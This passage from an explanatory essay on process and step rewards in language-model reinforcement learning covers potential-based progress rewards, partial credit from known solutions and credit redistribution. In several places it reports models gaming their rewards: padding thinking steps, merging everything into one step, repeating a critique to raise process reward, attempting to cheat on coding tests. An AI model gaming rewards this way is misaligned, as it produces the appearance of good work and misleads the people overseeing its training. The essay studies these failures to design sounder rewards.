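Other researchers have seen process rewards go wrong in ways that resemble the circling bicycle. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model that earned the sum of its step scores learned to write more thinking steps and fewer steps that worked towards a solution. When the researchers changed how they compared step scores, the model instead learned to put everything into a single enormous step. *Stop Summation* proposes using the lowest step score instead of the sum, so that an extra step can never raise the score, and adding a reward for answers that a program has checked. Even with this added reward, training collapsed at step 365 when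 the researchers doubled the process rewards.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques and earned process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training, the model kept repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

These cases argue strongly against training for a long time on the sum of a learned judge's scores. DeepSeek's word "inevitably" goes further than the evidence, though, because its trials took place early in one project. Two of DeepSeek's three reasons also apply only to rewards that depend on whether a step is correct.

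### Progress as a difference of potentials

A step can instead earn a reward for making success more likely, whether or not anyone can say that it is correct. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines process rewards in this way. Let s be the text so far, and let Φ(s) be the chance that a chosen model, called the prover, will reach the right answer from there. The reward for a step that leads from s to s′ is

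r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the formula for potential-based shaping with a discount factor of 1. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and finally 1. The four steps earn 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 0.8. The total is always the final result minus the starting chance, so every successful attempt at this problem earns 0.8 and every failed one earns −0.2. Progress rewards summed over a whole attempt therefore rank attempts exactly as the outcome reward does. The only difference is that progress rewards also show which steps raised or lowered the chance of success.

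For the same reason, these rewards cannot help the model learn from a group of failed attempts if the training method adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing attempts, since every total is −0.2. To learn from such a group, the method has to credit each step with the progress made in that step.

The prover also has to be a different model from the one in training. If the model in training almost always fails, its chance of success is near zero before and after every step, so no step seems to make progress. A prover that always succeeds would be equally uninformative. *Rewarding Progress* finds that even a prover weaker than the model in training can help it substantially. Searching among possible solutions with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than searching with a model that judged only final answers, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. The paper also reports better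 exploration during training.

Estimating these chances requires completing each partial attempt many times. A language model can do this because it can restart from any piece of text, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a robot cannot return to an earlier state at will. The forager could not use this method either.

Updating the prover during training also changes the potential, and *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the usual guarantee then no longer applies directly.

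### Partial credit from a known solution

The strongest recent evidence for step rewards comes from *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026). The method extracts a list of intermediate results from a known solution to each problem. The model earns a point whenever it reaches a new result on the list. If it reaches the final answer by another route, it gets credit for the whole list, so copying the known solution earns no extra reward.

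This reward is almost a difference of potentials, but it breaks the rule that the potential must be zero in every end state. Suppose three attempts reach none, two and five of the ten results on the list, and all three fail. Under the rule, each attempt would lose its points at the end, so all three would total zero. Fu and colleagues let failed attempts keep their points, so the totals are 0, 2 and 5, and the model can learn from the differences.

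They prove that the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward, provided that some policy reaches the answer with certainty. Without that condition, the reward can be higher for a policy that never reaches the answer than for one that sometimes does. For example, a policy that always reaches nine results but never the answer earns 9 points, while one that reaches the answer half the time, and otherwise nothing on the list, averages only 5.

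Fu and colleagues also calculate how quickly the learning signal from an outcome reward weakens as problems get longer. If a problem has n intermediate results and the model reaches each with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to p^(n/2). With p = 0.8, going from 10 results to 40 cuts the ratio by a factor of about 28, and compensating for that would take about 800 times as many attempts. With a separate reward for each step, the ratio falls far more slowly and sometimes rises.

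The experimental results match the calculation. On artificial tasks made up of many smaller problems, models trained with outcome rewards needed exponentially more attempts as the tasks grew longer. On extremely hard maths problems, outcome rewards led to no progress, while step rewards led to improvement when the trained model had plenty of room to write. But the method needs an existing solution to every training problem.

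### Using step scores to redistribute credit

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model has to ask for the information it needs. In one, the model questions a simulated patient and then chooses among four answers to a medical question. Outcome rewards improved the model's answers but didn't make its questions more informative.

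Zou and colleagues tested how much the model relied on the patient by replacing every reply with "Unknown". This lowered the model's score from 41.25% to 30.5% before training, but only from 61% to 55.5% after training, so the model had learned to depend less on the patient's replies. They explain this as a cycle in which a model that makes poor use of replies gains little from asking a good question, so training does not reinforce good questions. The model then gets few useful replies to learn from.

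Rough scores for each step can break the trap. The model gets +1 for a question if the reply contains useful information and −1 if not. When it updates its beliefs, it usually gets +1 if its confidence in the right answer rises and −1 if it falls. This second score is the sign of a difference of potentials, where the potential is the model's confidence in the right answer.

Zou and colleagues compared two uses for these scores. The first adds them to the reward. The second leaves the reward alone and changes how much credit each step receives:

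A_t ← A_t + λu_t

Here A_t is the advantage of step t, and λ sets the strength of the change. If an attempt has both good and bad steps, u_t is 1 divided by the number of good steps for each good step, and −1 divided by the number of bad steps for each bad one. With two good steps and one bad one, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The good steps always total 1 and the bad ones −1, so the values sum to zero and ten good steps share the same total credit as two. When the scores go into the reward instead, ten good steps add five times as much as two, which gives the model an incentive to produce more steps of whatever kind scores well.

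They then flipped some of the scores at random to see how mistakes affected each method. The table shows success rates on a task where the model has to work out a person's taste in films. With outcome rewards alone, the rate was 18.3%.

| Scores flipped | Added to the reward | Used to redistribute credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 80.3% |
| 20% | 32.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 30.3% |

Redistribution did better every time, but the size of its lead is uncertain. With 10% of the scores flipped, its success rate was only 40%, lower than with 20% flipped. At 50% the scores are noise and should give no benefit according to the paper's own theory, yet the success rate was still 12 points higher than with outcome rewards alone. So chance probably accounts for some of these differences. On a troubleshooting task, redistribution led by only one to three points.

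In another test, the researchers relabelled 30% of the bad steps as good. The model that received the scores as reward ended up with about six times as much text labelled good as bad, compared with 1.6 times under redistribution, and it succeeded less often (23.3% against 30.7%). This supports the idea that adding scores to the reward encourages the model to pursue high scores.

Redistribution lacks the guarantee that potentials have. It still makes highly scored steps more likely even when they do not affect the outcome, including in a group where every attempt fails. Zou and colleagues accept that added rewards may be suitable when they are potentials or accurate process rewards.

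### Rare success and missing knowledge

If rare success is the problem, easier tasks or a more capable model should be able to replace interim rewards. This happened in several cases. After the run with 156 steps of zero reward, Verma's remedy was to begin with easier tasks. When models were trained to write code for graphics chips, a stronger model made fewer attempts to cheat. R1-Zero learned to reason without any reward for individual steps.

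Fan and colleagues trained a model to check each step of a solution by rewarding it only for correctly predicting whether the final answer was right. A yes-or-no prediction is often right by luck, so the reward was never rare.

In the medical task, by contrast, success was common. After training with outcome rewards, the model chose the right answer at least half the time, but it still had not learned to ask better questions. It lacked the narrow causal knowledge of how its own questions affected its chance of success, which general medical knowledge did not supply.

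Most of the evidence therefore suggests that language models need interim rewards mainly because they rarely succeed, though missing causal knowledge is important when a model has to gather information. The two reasons are hard to separate completely, because a model with more knowledge also succeeds more often, and none of these experiments varied one while holding the other fixed. The coding model probably knew that passing the tests required a repair but could seldom find one, a limitation similar to that of the chess computer Deep Blue.
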